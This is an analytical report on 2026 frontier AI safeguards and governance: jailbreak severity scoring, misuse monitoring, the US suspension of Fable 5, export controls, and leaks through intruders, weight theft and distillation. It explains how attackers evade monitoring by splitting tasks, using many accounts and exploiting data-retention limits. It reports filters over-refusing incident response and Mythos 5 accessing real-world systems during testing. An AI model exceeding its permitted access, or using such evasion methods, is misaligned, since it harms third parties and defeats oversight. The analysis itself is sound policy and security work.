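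Anthropic has drafted a scale with its Glasswing partners that rates the severity of jailbreaks from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical). Reviewers score a jailbreak on how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of task it works on, how little effort it takes to turn into an attack, and how easily someone could find it. The total sets a minimum rating, which reviewers can raise if they think it underestimates the danger.

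The draft uses Log4Shell, a software flaw, as an example. A jailbreak that let a model discover the flaw in December 2021, when no other tool could, would have rated as serious. The same jailbreak would score zero today because every security scanner already detects the flaw. This is a sound way to measure what a jailbreak adds, but a developer could use it to play down an embarrassing failure by pointing to a rival model that can do the same thing, so it would be better for someone else to assign the score.

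Fixing a jailbreak can make a filter worse for legitimate users. In June, the US government restricted foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 because of one reported jailbreak. Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, so it suspended the model for everyone. It then trained a new classifier that blocks that method in more than 99% of cases, but it acknowledges that the classifier also flags more innocent requests during ordinary coding and debugging.

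### Monitoring after release

If determined people will sometimes get past the filters, the developer has to notice when they do. Monitoring reviews what users have already done, so it can use evidence that was not available to the filter when a request arrived. For example, a question about a company's login system means little on its own, but it is much more suspicious if the account has spent a week listing that company's servers.

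Patterns across an account also help with the problem of rare harm. If a filter wrongly flagged 1% of innocent requests at random, a user who sent 100 of them could expect about one flag, and an account with 20 would stand out. In practice, false flags are concentrated in certain accounts, because a security researcher will repeatedly set off a cybersecurity filter for the same reason an attacker would. A count of flags can therefore pick out suspicious accounts but can't show which belong to criminals. Someone has to read the conversations to find out, which is one purpose of keeping the data.

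Once a reviewer is confident of misuse, the company can warn the user, restrict the account or ban it. It can also publish a threat report, which describes how people tried to misuse its models. Such a report helps other developers look for the same behaviour and gives the public some evidence of how often misuse happens. Attackers can also learn from it what got someone else caught, so a company has reason to leave out the details of its detection methods. Anthropic has promised to give the US government its threat reports before it publishes them, and to tell officials quickly about significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse.

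Anthropic has also opened a channel for researchers to report jailbreaks of Fable 5, and in June it said it was creating a team to monitor the main reporting channels around the clock. For the most severe jailbreaks, it promises to start deploying countermeasures as soon as it confirms their severity. These arrangements help only if the person who finds a jailbreak wants the company to know about it.

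Attackers can make monitoring harder by splitting a task into parts that look harmless on their own. Anthropic's safeguards handle this fairly well within one conversation. In one test, a simulated user asked for the parts of an online influence campaign one at a time, as if each were a separate technical question. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5 refused the later requests because of what the user had assembled through the earlier ones. A model can't do this if the user spreads the parts across different conversations, because it has access only to the current one, so only a system that compares stored records could connect them.

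Even that system may fail if the attacker uses many accounts. The developer then has to work out that the accounts belong to one person, perhaps from a shared payment method or the timing of requests. If it bans only some of them, the attacker can continue with the rest.

Filters can also take time to react. On ExploitBench, the test built from flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, Fable 5's filters flagged 407 of 410 runs, but only after an average of 27 turns. Anthropic reports that the filters kept the model from making any progress on its cyber tests, so those early turns may have achieved little. Still, an attacker with many accounts could try to get some work from each before the filters react. An attacker can also spread requests over more than 30 days, by which time Anthropic has usually deleted the records of the earliest ones.

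Some customers have agreements that bar the developer from keeping their data, often for good reason. A law firm or hospital, for example, doesn't want copies of its files on another company's computers. Without stored data, the developer has to rely on what its filters catch while the model is being used. The 30-day rule largely closed this gap for Anthropic's strongest models, but it doesn't cover weaker ones, which can still help with some attacks.

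Resellers also make monitoring harder. A company that builds a product on Claude may send requests from thousands of people through one account. If the company doesn't label the requests by user, the model's developer sees a mix of unrelated requests and can't pick out a user who is planning an attack. Banning the account would cut off every user, and the developer would lose a large customer. Asking the reseller to investigate would often be better, but the developer would then depend on the reseller's honesty and competence.

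This monitoring reduces users' privacy, as Commey points out, because it exposes their requests and answers to the provider. Anthropic's log of who looks at the data should discourage casual snooping, but it would not help much if an intruder copied all the stored data.

### What the filters cost defenders

When Hugging Face's staff responded to the July 2026 break-in, commercial AI models refused to analyse records of the attack, so the staff used an open-weight model they hosted themselves.

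Anthropic's own categories list log analysis and incident response as benign, so a refusal of this kind would count as a mistake under its rules. The mistake is understandable, because the records of an attack contain the attacker's commands and often the attacker's code, which is much the same text a filter would process during a real attack. The two cases differ in who is asking and why, and a filter on a public model has little evidence of either.

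Hugging Face was unusually well placed to cope because its business is hosting and sharing AI models. A hospital in the same position would probably have had neither the hardware to run the model nor staff who could set it up. Vetted access would help only if the hospital had applied in advance. Anthropic aims to decide on applications within two days, which is quick for a review, but a hospital responding to a break-in would need access much sooner.

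Commey recommends separately measuring how much safeguards deter misuse and how much they hinder legitimate users. In his model of open-weight releases, default safeguards reduce opportunistic misuse by a fraction δ and reduce the benefit to defenders by a fraction *f*. The same two quantities are useful for judging a filter on a hosted model. A safeguard with a high δ may still do more harm than good if *f* is also high, particularly if the most capable attackers get around it and the defenders don't.

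The incident at Hugging Face suggests that *f* can be large during an emergency, when it does the most harm. An average over all sessions would not reveal this, because very few sessions take place during an emergency. Developers could test for it by giving their filters the records of past attacks, with questions an investigator would ask, and publishing how often the model refuses. This test seems at least as important as the usual tests with harmless questions on sensitive subjects, on which Fable 5 refused almost nothing.

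### Public releases at the end of 2026

When Anthropic launched Fable 5's successor in September, it again released one model in two forms, Fable 5.1 for the public and Mythos 5.1, with fewer safeguards, for approved users.

OpenAI described its approach on 18 November in *Managing frontier AI risk*. The approach combines training the model to behave well, keeping it in isolated environments during research, blocking harmful requests, and monitoring. Most of the new measures concern what models do inside the company, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026). For a public release, OpenAI runs further safety tests, examines alerts the model set off while employees used it, and has outside parties test its protections against misuse.

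A model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before they move from research to use by employees, and again before they reach the public. OpenAI said it had held back some models, including GPT-6.1 Astra, when they needed more time to meet its standards. It also said that it now monitors most internal and external use. This is an improvement, but the unmonitored external use matters because someone planning an attack would look for it.

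Twelve days later, Anthropic went further and paused the general release of new frontier models, as Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. According to Crossmap News' *Anthropic pauses widespread release of new advanced AI models* (2026), the pause will last until the company develops better internal systems for flagging harmful use. In June, by contrast, Anthropic had been willing to launch with crude filters and refine them afterwards.

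Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced the pause in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He argues that the risk of misuse depends heavily on which safeguards developers choose and how they test them. He still considers halting AI development neither feasible nor desirable, but thinks the industry should slow down enough to develop AI safely. Anthropic separately delayed the main training run for its next model by at least six weeks, to January. Rojas (2026) notes in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that this delay does not affect the models already on sale.

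The pause on releases does not withdraw those models either, so their filters and monitors still have to work every day. The pause gives Anthropic time to improve them without a launch deadline, but it costs the company sales. Someone will eventually have to decide whether the filters have improved enough to end the pause. A company can make its filters look better by blocking more innocent requests, or make its product more pleasant by missing more harmful ones, so outsiders will need figures for both to judge whether Anthropic was right to end the pause.

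## Government review and suspension of releases

Anthropic itself decided to pause new releases in November 2026, and under current US law it will also decide when to resume. Governments can intervene in such decisions by making a company publish its risk assessments, asking to test a model before outsiders get it, or using powers written for other purposes to take a model off the market. In June 2026 the US government set up a voluntary review, and ten days later it used export controls against two models already in use.

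### Duties to publish

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, in force since January 2026, places its heaviest duties on companies that train very large models and earn more than $500 million a year. These companies must publish a framework explaining how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. When they release a new model, they must also publish summaries of their risk assessments, the results, and how much outside evaluators were involved. They may redact details to protect trade secrets, public safety or national security.

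Under the Act, no test result by itself blocks a release. A company could report that its model writes working attacks on every major browser and start selling it the same day. But the Act requires a company to follow its own framework, and the state can seek up to $1 million for each violation. If a company has promised not to release a model above some threshold without certain safeguards, releasing one without them is illegal. This gives companies a reason to promise little, and most frameworks were already vague before the Act took effect. A company can also rewrite its framework, as long as it publishes any important change and the reasons for it within 30 days.

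The European Union's rules come closer to making a model's release depend on the results of its evaluation. The AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them and reduce serious risks, and following the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI (2025) is one way to comply. A company that signs the Code's chapter on safety and security agrees to define in advance how much risk it will accept, and to go ahead with a model only if it judges the risks acceptable. The company sends its evaluation and reasoning to the European Commission's AI Office, but the public may get only a summary.

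A signatory has agreed not to release a model that fails its test, but it sets the passing standard and judges the results itself. It doesn't need the AI Office's approval before a launch. The Commission's main powers apply once a model is on the market. Since August 2026 it has been able to fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover, and it can also tell the developer to restrict or withdraw a model.

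### The June 2026 executive order

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), on 2 June. It directs several agencies to develop classified tests of AI models' cyber abilities and to set a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". After consulting other officials, the NSA director decides which models qualify.

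The order also told the agencies to design a voluntary framework within 60 days. A developer that takes part can ask whether a model it is still building qualifies, give the government access for up to 30 days before the planned release to "other trusted partners", and work with officials to choose the first outside users. AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026) instead describes up to 30 days of vetting before public release. Under the order's rule, the government could have had Mythos Preview for a month before Project Glasswing's members did. The order sets no minimum gap between the partners' access and the public's.

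The 30-day review period was a compromise. According to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a rejected draft from May allowed up to 90 days, and some industry officials wanted 14. Thirty days is long enough to find weaknesses like those AISI's testers found in Fable 5 within a week, but it leaves little time for the developer to fix them and for the government to test the fixes.

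A developer can decline to take part. The order rules out using this section to create a mandatory licence for new models. Just Security, a legal forum, argues that the president could not have created one by order without authority from an existing statute or a new one from Congress, and that the courts would soon have blocked an attempt. The White House could still apply public pressure. Hale (2026), in *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'*, reported on 24 June that the White House was urging Meta to submit its models, as OpenAI, Google and others already did.

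### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The agencies had barely begun to design the framework when Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June, but the company says US officials helped test Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before.

According to Anthropic, it received a directive at 5:21 pm Eastern time on Friday 12 June suspending access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States. The ban covered Anthropic's foreign employees. Its literal wording also covered AISI's testers in Britain.

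The directive did not restrict American users, but it took effect immediately, and Anthropic shut off both models for everyone because it could not check nationality in real time. Checking passports would not have fully solved the problem, because many people use a model through another business's software. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* explains that such a business might have to determine which of its employees and contractors were foreign nationals and whether its tools sent their requests to a restricted model.

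Greenberg Traurig calls this the first known use of US export controls against a particular frontier model. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had issued the directive. Export controls let the government act fast because Congress exempted most decisions under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the department's main export control statute, from the usual rules on public notice and court review. The administration could not make Anthropic seek approval before the launch, but three days later it was able to cut off most of the world's access to the model.

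Officials said little in public about their reasons. Anthropic reported that the letter cited national security authorities without detailing the concern, and that the government had otherwise offered only verbal evidence. Most of what outsiders know about the alleged jailbreak therefore comes from Anthropic, which wanted the ban lifted.

On 12 June Anthropic said it understood the concern to be a single narrow method, essentially asking Fable 5 to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws. The company had seen a demonstration in which the method found a few minor, previously known vulnerabilities. It replied that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same flaws without a jailbreak.

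Anthropic gave a fuller account on 30 June. The report that alarmed the government came from researchers at Amazon, which is both a Glasswing partner and a major supplier of Anthropic's computing power. Anthropic also disclosed, as it had not in its first statement, that Fable 5 had in one case written code showing how to exploit a flaw. Exploits were the main reason for restricting Mythos Preview in April, so the government had some grounds to take the report seriously.

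Anthropic then tested whether weaker models could do what the Amazon report described. Several found the same vulnerabilities, including GPT-5.5, Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, and Anthropic's own Opus 4.8. All of the models it tried, at least eight, could also produce the same demonstration of the exploit, including Claude Haiku 4.5, from Anthropic's smallest and cheapest line.

If these results are right, the output in the Amazon report gave attackers nothing they didn't already have. The tests are weaker evidence about what other abilities the technique might expose, because a small model can match a large one on an easy flaw and fail completely on a hard one. The important question was whether the technique also worked on targets that only Fable 5 could break. Anthropic says the technique exposed no abilities unique to its strongest models, but its account doesn't describe any attempt to use it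 on harder targets.

The company had some outside support. Alex Stamos, a former Facebook security chief who now works for an AI security firm, reviewed an analysis of the Amazon research and told reporters that almost nobody in the cybersecurity industry saw a factual basis for the government's action. Anthropic reports that researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". Such support would be striking because the Commerce Department issued the ban, but this account comes from Anthropic.

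On 26 June the government let a small group of American cyber defenders and infrastructure providers use Mythos 5 again. Fable 5, the version meant for the public, had more safeguards but remained unavailable for the next few days. Officials could approve each Mythos 5 user by name, which they could not do for Fable 5. Glasswing's foreign partners still had to wait for access to Mythos 5.

The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. The main technical change was the filter that Anthropic had trained to block the method described in the Amazon report. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to future models and their safeguards, staff to work with its evaluators, and computing power for its tests.

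### GPT-5.6 Sol and the approved customers

On the same day that Mythos 5 returned, OpenAI limited access to GPT-5.6 Sol at the government's request. At first, only customers approved by the administration could use the model. AsiaOne reports that there were about 20 of these customers and that OpenAI did not name them. OpenAI said the model did not cross the company's risk threshold and was better at finding and fixing flaws than at carrying out attacks. But it acknowledged that the model might create unforeseen risks when combined with other tools.

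The company complied, but objected to this kind of process becoming the "long-term default". It expected to offer the model more widely within weeks, and by August the public was using it.

The administration had ordered Anthropic to impose a restriction but only asked OpenAI for one. In practice the difference may have been small, since OpenAI had just seen what could happen to a company that launched before arguing its case. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argued that day that the supposedly voluntary programme had become compulsory approval, and cited both cases as evidence.

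Critics objected most to the lack of rules. Lori Trahan, a Democratic congresswoman who co-wrote a bipartisan bill to regulate AI, complained that political appointees were choosing which companies got the newest model, one by one: "No law. No process. No oversight." Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, called the system "almost vibes-based" in remarks reported by PYMNTS. He blamed officials who had dismissed the risks and so had not hired the experts they would need.

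Trahan and Khan both have ties to the opposing party, but the Foundation for American Innovation made much the same complaint. A company that wanted to comply in June had no public standard for what result would satisfy the government.

### Whether a jailbreak justifies a recall

Anthropic argued on 12 June that a narrow jailbreak should not be enough to recall a model used by hundreds of millions of people. It said that applying that standard to everyone would essentially stop every leading developer from releasing anything new.

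There is a serious case for the government's caution. The model behind Fable 5's filters wrote working attacks on Firefox in most of Anthropic's own tests. When someone first gets past the filters, nobody knows whether the gap is small or the start of a large one. Anthropic can switch off a hosted model in an evening, and that decision, unlike an attack on a hospital, can be reversed once the facts are clear.

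A rule that any jailbreak justifies recall would forbid almost every capable model, because testers can get some prohibited help from all of them. It would have forbidden the launch of Fable 5, since AISI had found a narrow jailbreak before the release and Anthropic's system card disclosed it. If US officials considered that jailbreak unacceptable, they should have objected during the testing, in which they took part.

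The rule would also discourage testing for jailbreaks. Developers depend on partners, academics and bounty hunters to report weaknesses that need fixing. If one report can take a product off the market for weeks, developers have reason to invite fewer testers and keep their findings quiet. Rivals would also have an incentive to search for jailbreaks and report them directly to the government.

A better test would first consider how much the jailbreak adds to what attackers can already do, as Anthropic's draft severity scale does, and then how quickly the developer can block it. By that test, a universal jailbreak of Fable 5 would justify an immediate shutdown. A method that helps a user find known flaws, which a much cheaper model also finds, would justify a fix while the model stays on sale.

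Officials sometimes have to act before they can make that comparison, and a suspension of a few days while experts checked the Amazon report would have been defensible. Eighteen days is harder to justify, because Anthropic could test the claim by running the same request through other models. The remedy also fitted the danger poorly, since an American criminal could have used the jailbreak as easily as a foreign one if Anthropic had not decided to shut everyone out.

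The suspension also hurt security, because Glasswing's members lost access to Mythos 5 for at least two weeks. They presumably still had the older Mythos Preview, since the directive did not cover Anthropic's other models.

### A framework that outsiders could not read

The order's 60 days ended at the start of August. On 3 August the White House said it had finalised the voluntary framework. *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026) reported that the White House did not disclose the document, the measures it would use in tests, or when companies would begin using the framework. The framework was still secret in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

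On 9 September, 28 organisations, ranging from the Center for American Progress on the left to Americans for Prosperity on the right, asked the president to publish the White House AI framework. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) accepted that some parts might have to stay confidential, but asked for the standards, requirements and structure to be made public. It also warned that sharing the framework only with the largest companies would put smaller and open-source developers at a disadvantage.

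This last complaint is persuasive. A small company can't prepare for a test it has never heard of, and its investors can't estimate how long a review might delay a product. Keeping the test questions secret is reasonable, because a developer who knew them could train its model to do badly on them and stay below the threshold. Secrecy is much harder to defend for the procedure, including who decides, how long they have, and what a company can do if it disagrees.

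In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) called the arrangement a de facto licensing system and noted that outsiders did not know which models it covered or whether it prevented developers from sharing models with other governments. The second question matters to AISI, which tests American models for the British government and can hardly do so if the US government stops developers from sharing them.

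### The White House Accord

On 29 September, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The administration uses "Super Intelligence" to mean AI in general. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president used the launch to praise working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

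The accord had no deadlines until the companies met the administration's AI task force in early December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists what each company then agreed to do. By 31 December, each must form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, each must have minimum internal standards for those controls, and will aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance.

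These steps are useful because an auditor inside the company can examine what readers of a system card can't, such as whether staff followed the release procedure. The auditor can also take complaints to a board committee instead of the executives who want to launch. But Stan points out that the pledges are still voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline. None of the five commitments requires a company to delay a release if its auditor finds a serious fault, or to publish the auditor's findings. The company also chooses and pays the auditor.

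Financial audits have some of the same weaknesses, but the law requires them, sets standards for them and punishes false accounts. The accord could develop in that direction, since Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering giving it legal force.

### Who should judge a release

Anthropic says the government should be able to block an unsafe release. In June it objected to how officials had done so. The company wants a statutory process that is transparent, fair, clear and based on technical facts.

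Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had proposed something similar two days before the ban. In his essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he complained that AI was moving much faster than political institutions. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that he wanted the executive order to go further and require testing for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and AI that automates AI research. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) compares the plan to the Federal Aviation Administration's testing of aircraft.

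In November Amodei offered an early outline of legislation with five parts:

- risk assessments
- testing and auditing
- "embedded evaluators", who are outside experts with access like an employee's
- speed limits to stop AI from fully taking over the work of improving AI
- measures to pace the most advanced development

Anthropic has already begun working with embedded evaluators, without waiting for a law. Outside testers often get too little time and information, and embedding them could fix this, but a company that invites evaluators can also end the arrangement.

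Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, writes that Amodei's proposals have been received coolly outside Anthropic. Their prospects may improve in January, when Democrats take control of both houses of Congress. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, reports that Democratic leaders want a bill, though the White House may resist it. An established company can benefit from rules that a new competitor would struggle to afford, which is a reason to read the details closely but doesn't make the proposals wrong.

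The case for taking release decisions away from developers starts with their conflict of interest. A developer earns money from a launch, while strangers suffer most of the harm from an attack. The pressure to release is greatest when a rival is about to launch.

The June case is the best evidence on the other side. Officials who lacked a published standard suspended a model over something that cheaper models could do, and they did not publicly explain why. The government also has its own interests. The NSA, whose director decides which models the order covers, both attacks and protects systems, and it could see a powerful hacking tool up to a month before the defenders do. Political motives can also affect decisions. David Sacks, a presidential adviser, said on a podcast that Amodei had come to Washington and "basically said that he had created a cyber weapon". This doesn't prove that anyone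 wanted to punish Anthropic, but if someone did, the company couldn't prove it because the process is secret.

Developers should not be the only judges of their own releases, but officials with unlimited discretion would have conflicts of interest too. A law could have independent testers measure the model, require an agency to compare the result with a published threshold within a fixed time, and let a developer that lost demand written reasons and appeal to a court. The developer would still do most of the testing, because it knows the model best, and would have to supply evidence that others can check. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) similarly calls for verifiable evidence instead of faith in institutions.

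Much of what such a law would need does not exist yet. The Institute for Security and Technology reviewed a rival proposal from OpenAI and found that it specified how federal law would override state law in far more detail than how anyone would measure risk, set thresholds or run the institutions that assess models. Anthropic's plan faces the same practical problem. A regulator may also rely too much on the company it regulates. The FAA let Boeing employees do much of the work of certifying the 737 MAX, and two of the aircraft crashed within five months of each other. An AI regulator with few experts would be under even more pressure to rely on the company.

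### Use behind closed doors

Rules that apply only at public release come too late for some risks. Toh (2026), in *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI*, published by the Brennan Center for Justice, argues that safeguards must also cover risky uses of advanced models out of public view. MacCarthy and Beier (2026), in *It's Time to Regulate the AI Development Process*, apply the point to that summer's attacks on Hugging Face and on government websites in Australia and the United States, which resulted from AI companies' experiments. The companies had not released the models involved, so even a perfect pre-release review would not have prevented the attacks.

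The executive order does little to address this problem. A developer may ask the NSA about a model it is still building, but the government's 30 days of access come before release to partners, when the company's staff may already have been using the model for months. California's Act goes a little further. It requires a large developer's framework to cover catastrophic risks from the developer's own use of its models. The developer must also regularly send the state a summary of its assessments of those risks, but the Act gives the state no power to stop the work described.

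MacCarthy and Beier want policymakers to oversee the creation of scientific protocols for AI research itself. Such rules would be harder to enforce than rules on sales because experiments, unlike launches, aren't public. They could also slow the tests that reveal dangerous abilities, so a sensible rule would focus on test conditions, such as how well the company isolates the model and who can stop the test. Embedded evaluators would help more than a review before launch because they would be on site during the experiments.

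## How restricted access leaks

The US government could take Fable 5 off the market because Anthropic controlled access to every copy. Vetting, filters and government reviews all depend on that control, and a developer can lose it without releasing anything. Outsiders can use an approved user's access, steal the weights, or train a rival model on the restricted model's answers.

### The unauthorised use of Mythos Preview

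On 21 April 2026, two weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, Bloomberg reported that a small group of outsiders had been using it. The group used a private Discord channel to gather information about unreleased AI models. According to The Next Web, its members gave Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration.

The group seems to have gained access without a sophisticated hack. According to VKTR, they made an educated guess about where the model was located and used access that one person had as an employee of an Anthropic contractor. Fortune (2026) reports that the guess drew on information about Anthropic's past practices, which other hackers had obtained from Mercor, an AI training startup. The group thus apparently benefited from weaknesses at two outside companies.

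Anthropic confirmed much less than this. It told Bloomberg that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access "through one of our third-party vendor environments", and that it had no evidence the access had affected its own systems or gone beyond the vendor's. The live demonstration is good evidence that the group could use the model in April. The evidence that the group got in on launch day is weaker, because Landymore traces that claim to a single source who spoke to Bloomberg.

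Bloomberg also reported that the group had used the model continuously but not for cyberattacks. That is plausible for hobbyists who collect news of unreleased models, though outsiders had little way to check it. The group still had access when the story appeared. Anthropic mentioned an investigation in its statement but did not say whether it had cut the group off, so the access may have lasted longer than two weeks.

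The group could use a hosted model but, as far as anyone has reported, did not obtain its weights. Someone with worse intentions could have done a lot in that time, since Anthropic's own engineers, with no security training, had obtained a working exploit overnight. A developer can end such access within minutes of learning about it. It can't take back the model's answers, but if it kept records, it can see which flaws the intruder learned about and warn the software's makers.

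Detecting intruders is the hard part. An intruder who comes in through a contractor's environment looks like the contractor, and one who asks for nothing dangerous gives a misuse filter nothing to flag. Anthropic's reference to "a report" suggests, but does not prove, that the company learned of the group from journalists.

### Why more partners mean more leaks

Suppose, for illustration, that each organisation with access has a 1% chance per year of letting an outsider in, independently of the others. With *n* organisations, the chance of at least one failure in a given year is 1 − 0.99^*n*. That is about 40% for 50 organisations, roughly the number Anthropic first admitted to Project Glasswing, and 87% for 200, roughly the number after the June expansion. To keep the yearly risk for 200 organisations below 10%, each would have to fail less than once in about 1,900 years.

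Real failures aren't independent, because many companies use the same contractors and software. That makes a year with no failures somewhat more likely than the formula implies, but one bad supplier could expose several partners at once. Counting organisations also understates the problem, because a bank with 75 approved users has 75 people who might lend out an account or be tricked, plus any contractors who can reach the same systems.

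Partners can also cause trouble by accident. In July, Anthropic disclosed that a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left a test environment connected to the internet, and that models including Mythos 5 had gained unauthorised access to real-world systems from it (Axios, *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing*, 2026). Each organisation had relied on the other to close the connection, or the two had at least failed to agree on who would.

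The risk of leaks doesn't justify keeping a programme small, because that would leave nearly all defenders without help. But a developer that expands a programme should expect some access to leak and plan to find leaks quickly.

### Why stolen weights cannot be recalled

A thief who copies a model's weights gets the whole model and can remove its safeguards, and the developer sees none of the thief's requests. Stealing Fable 5's weights would defeat almost all of its protections, because its filters are separate programs that the thief doesn't have to run.

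The developer can't undo the theft. Prosecutors might charge the thief and police might seize a server, but anyone can duplicate a file, so nobody could be sure of having found every copy. The developer might not even notice the theft, because its own copy would still be there. The most useful response would be to assume that attackers now have the capability and to help defenders fix their software faster.

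Hardware costs do little to prevent the use of stolen model weights, because the groups most able to steal them can usually afford to run them, and could also publish them or sell access.

*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Nevo, Lahav and colleagues at RAND, an American research institute, lists 38 ways of attacking a developer to get its weights. It proposes five security levels, each defined by the kind of attacker it should stop.

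| Security level | Attackers it should usually stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professionals looking for easy targets |
| 3 | Organised criminal groups and insiders |
| 4 | Leading state hacking agencies in their routine operations |
| 5 | The most capable state agencies, when the weights are a top priority |

Each level is much harder to reach than the one before, and RAND thought a company would probably need help from the national security community to reach the fifth. When Anthropic tightened its security in May 2025, it aimed to stop most attackers but not state programmes that targeted the company specifically, which is somewhere around RAND's third level. A year later, Mythos Preview was a much more attractive target for theft.

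### Developers' security in 2026

OpenAI had tightened its security by 2025, partly out of fear of espionage. Maginative's *Inside OpenAI's Security Lockdown* describes fingerprint scanners at office doors and isolated, offline computers for proprietary technology. The company was also "aggressively" adding security staff, according to a person quoted in OODA Loop's *OpenAI clamps down on security after foreign spying threats*. Offline storage works well for research that only a few people need, but it can't protect the copies of a model that serve customers, because those copies have to answer requests from the internet.

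Outsiders rarely learn how well such measures work. They got some evidence in October 2026, when Cathedral, a security startup a few months old, said its AI agents had got into Anthropic's internal systems in under 12 hours. Chowdhary (2026), in *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours*, writes that Cathedral was working under a programme that lets outside researchers test Anthropic's systems and report what they find. The agents got in through other companies' business software and reached meeting transcripts, salary details and staff messages about Anthropic's advanced models.

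Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had reached a limited set of sales, personnel and IT systems, but said Cathedral had not reached source code, model weights or customers' conversations with Claude. Anthropic also said that Cathedral had first spent days trying and failing to break into Anthropic's own software, as Tangermann (2026) reports in *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours*. If so, the 12 hours may cover only the successful part of a longer attempt.

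The two companies disagree about how much the intrusion matters. Cathedral presented it as a wake-up call for American business. Anthropic accused Cathedral of exaggerating the national security implications, breaking the programme's rules and not disclosing everything it had done. Cathedral sells security tools, so it benefits from publicity about a famous victim, and Anthropic has an interest in making the intrusion look minor.

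Alex Stamos, who had defended Anthropic in the June dispute over Fable 5, reviewed Cathedral's draft report for the *Washington Post*. He thought the researchers had found a significant problem, common among companies that connect outside software to their own systems, and that Anthropic could have managed its suppliers better. His view appears in 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), a Chinese summary of the *Post* story. He seems right, especially since a supplier was also the weak point in April.

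The intrusion provides little direct evidence about how secure the weights are, because a careful company keeps them well away from its sales software. But staff messages could help a thief work out who has access to a model and whom to deceive. Anthropic's monitoring flagged "some" of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and the company cut off access the same day, but a thief would not have reported the activity that the monitoring missed.

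Cathedral's agents also make RAND's scale harder to apply. The scale ranks attackers largely by their resources, but a small company with good agents can now attempt work that once took a large team. If that continues, a developer will have to keep improving its security just to stay at the same level, partly because of models like its own.

Restricted access can also leak through insiders. On 9 October the FBI arrested an OpenAI engineer after the company found a hidden recording device in a conference room. *Saudi national accused of planting recording device in OpenAI executive conference room* (Compton and Casiano, 2026) reports that executives used the room for confidential discussions of research, product plans and business opportunities. OpenAI told the FBI about the device and dismissed the engineer, according to Lacsina's *OpenAI engineer arrested over hidden recording device in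 executive meeting room*. The engineer has pleaded not guilty.

Al-Monitor's *Saudi employee arrested for allegedly bugging OpenAI office* (2026) notes that it was unclear what, if anything, the device had recorded, and TechSpot reported that OpenAI saw no sign of access to its weights. A microphone can't copy a model, but it could pick up research methods. Those would help a well-funded rival build something similar, though far more slowly than if it had the weights.

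Companies had accused insiders of taking such knowledge before. In a 2025 lawsuit, xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, alleged that a former researcher had admitted stealing secrets about its Grok models to take to OpenAI, according to Bloomberg Government's *X.AI Researcher Stole Trade Secrets to Take To OpenAI, Suit Says* (2025). Background checks help with some insiders, but a researcher who steals secrets when changing jobs may have been honest when hired.

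### How distillation copies a skill

To distil a model, a company sends it many questions, stores the answers and trains its own model on them. Each training step adjusts the "student" model's weights so that each word of the "teacher" model's answer becomes slightly more probable. Developers routinely do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions.

A developer distilling its own model can train the student on the probability the teacher gave to every possible next word. An outsider usually gets only the words the teacher produced, which carry less information, so the outsider needs many more answers. The student also has to be a fairly strong model already, or it will imitate the style of an expert's answers without being able to solve new problems.

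If Fable 5's filters work, a student model distilled from its answers trains on no browser exploits, but it does train on a lot of excellent programming. If hacking skill comes from general ability, as Carlini and colleagues believe, the student may also learn some hacking from that programming. Nobody has published a good measurement of how much. It would be worth measuring, because filtering out dangerous answers would not stop a student from learning to hack this way.

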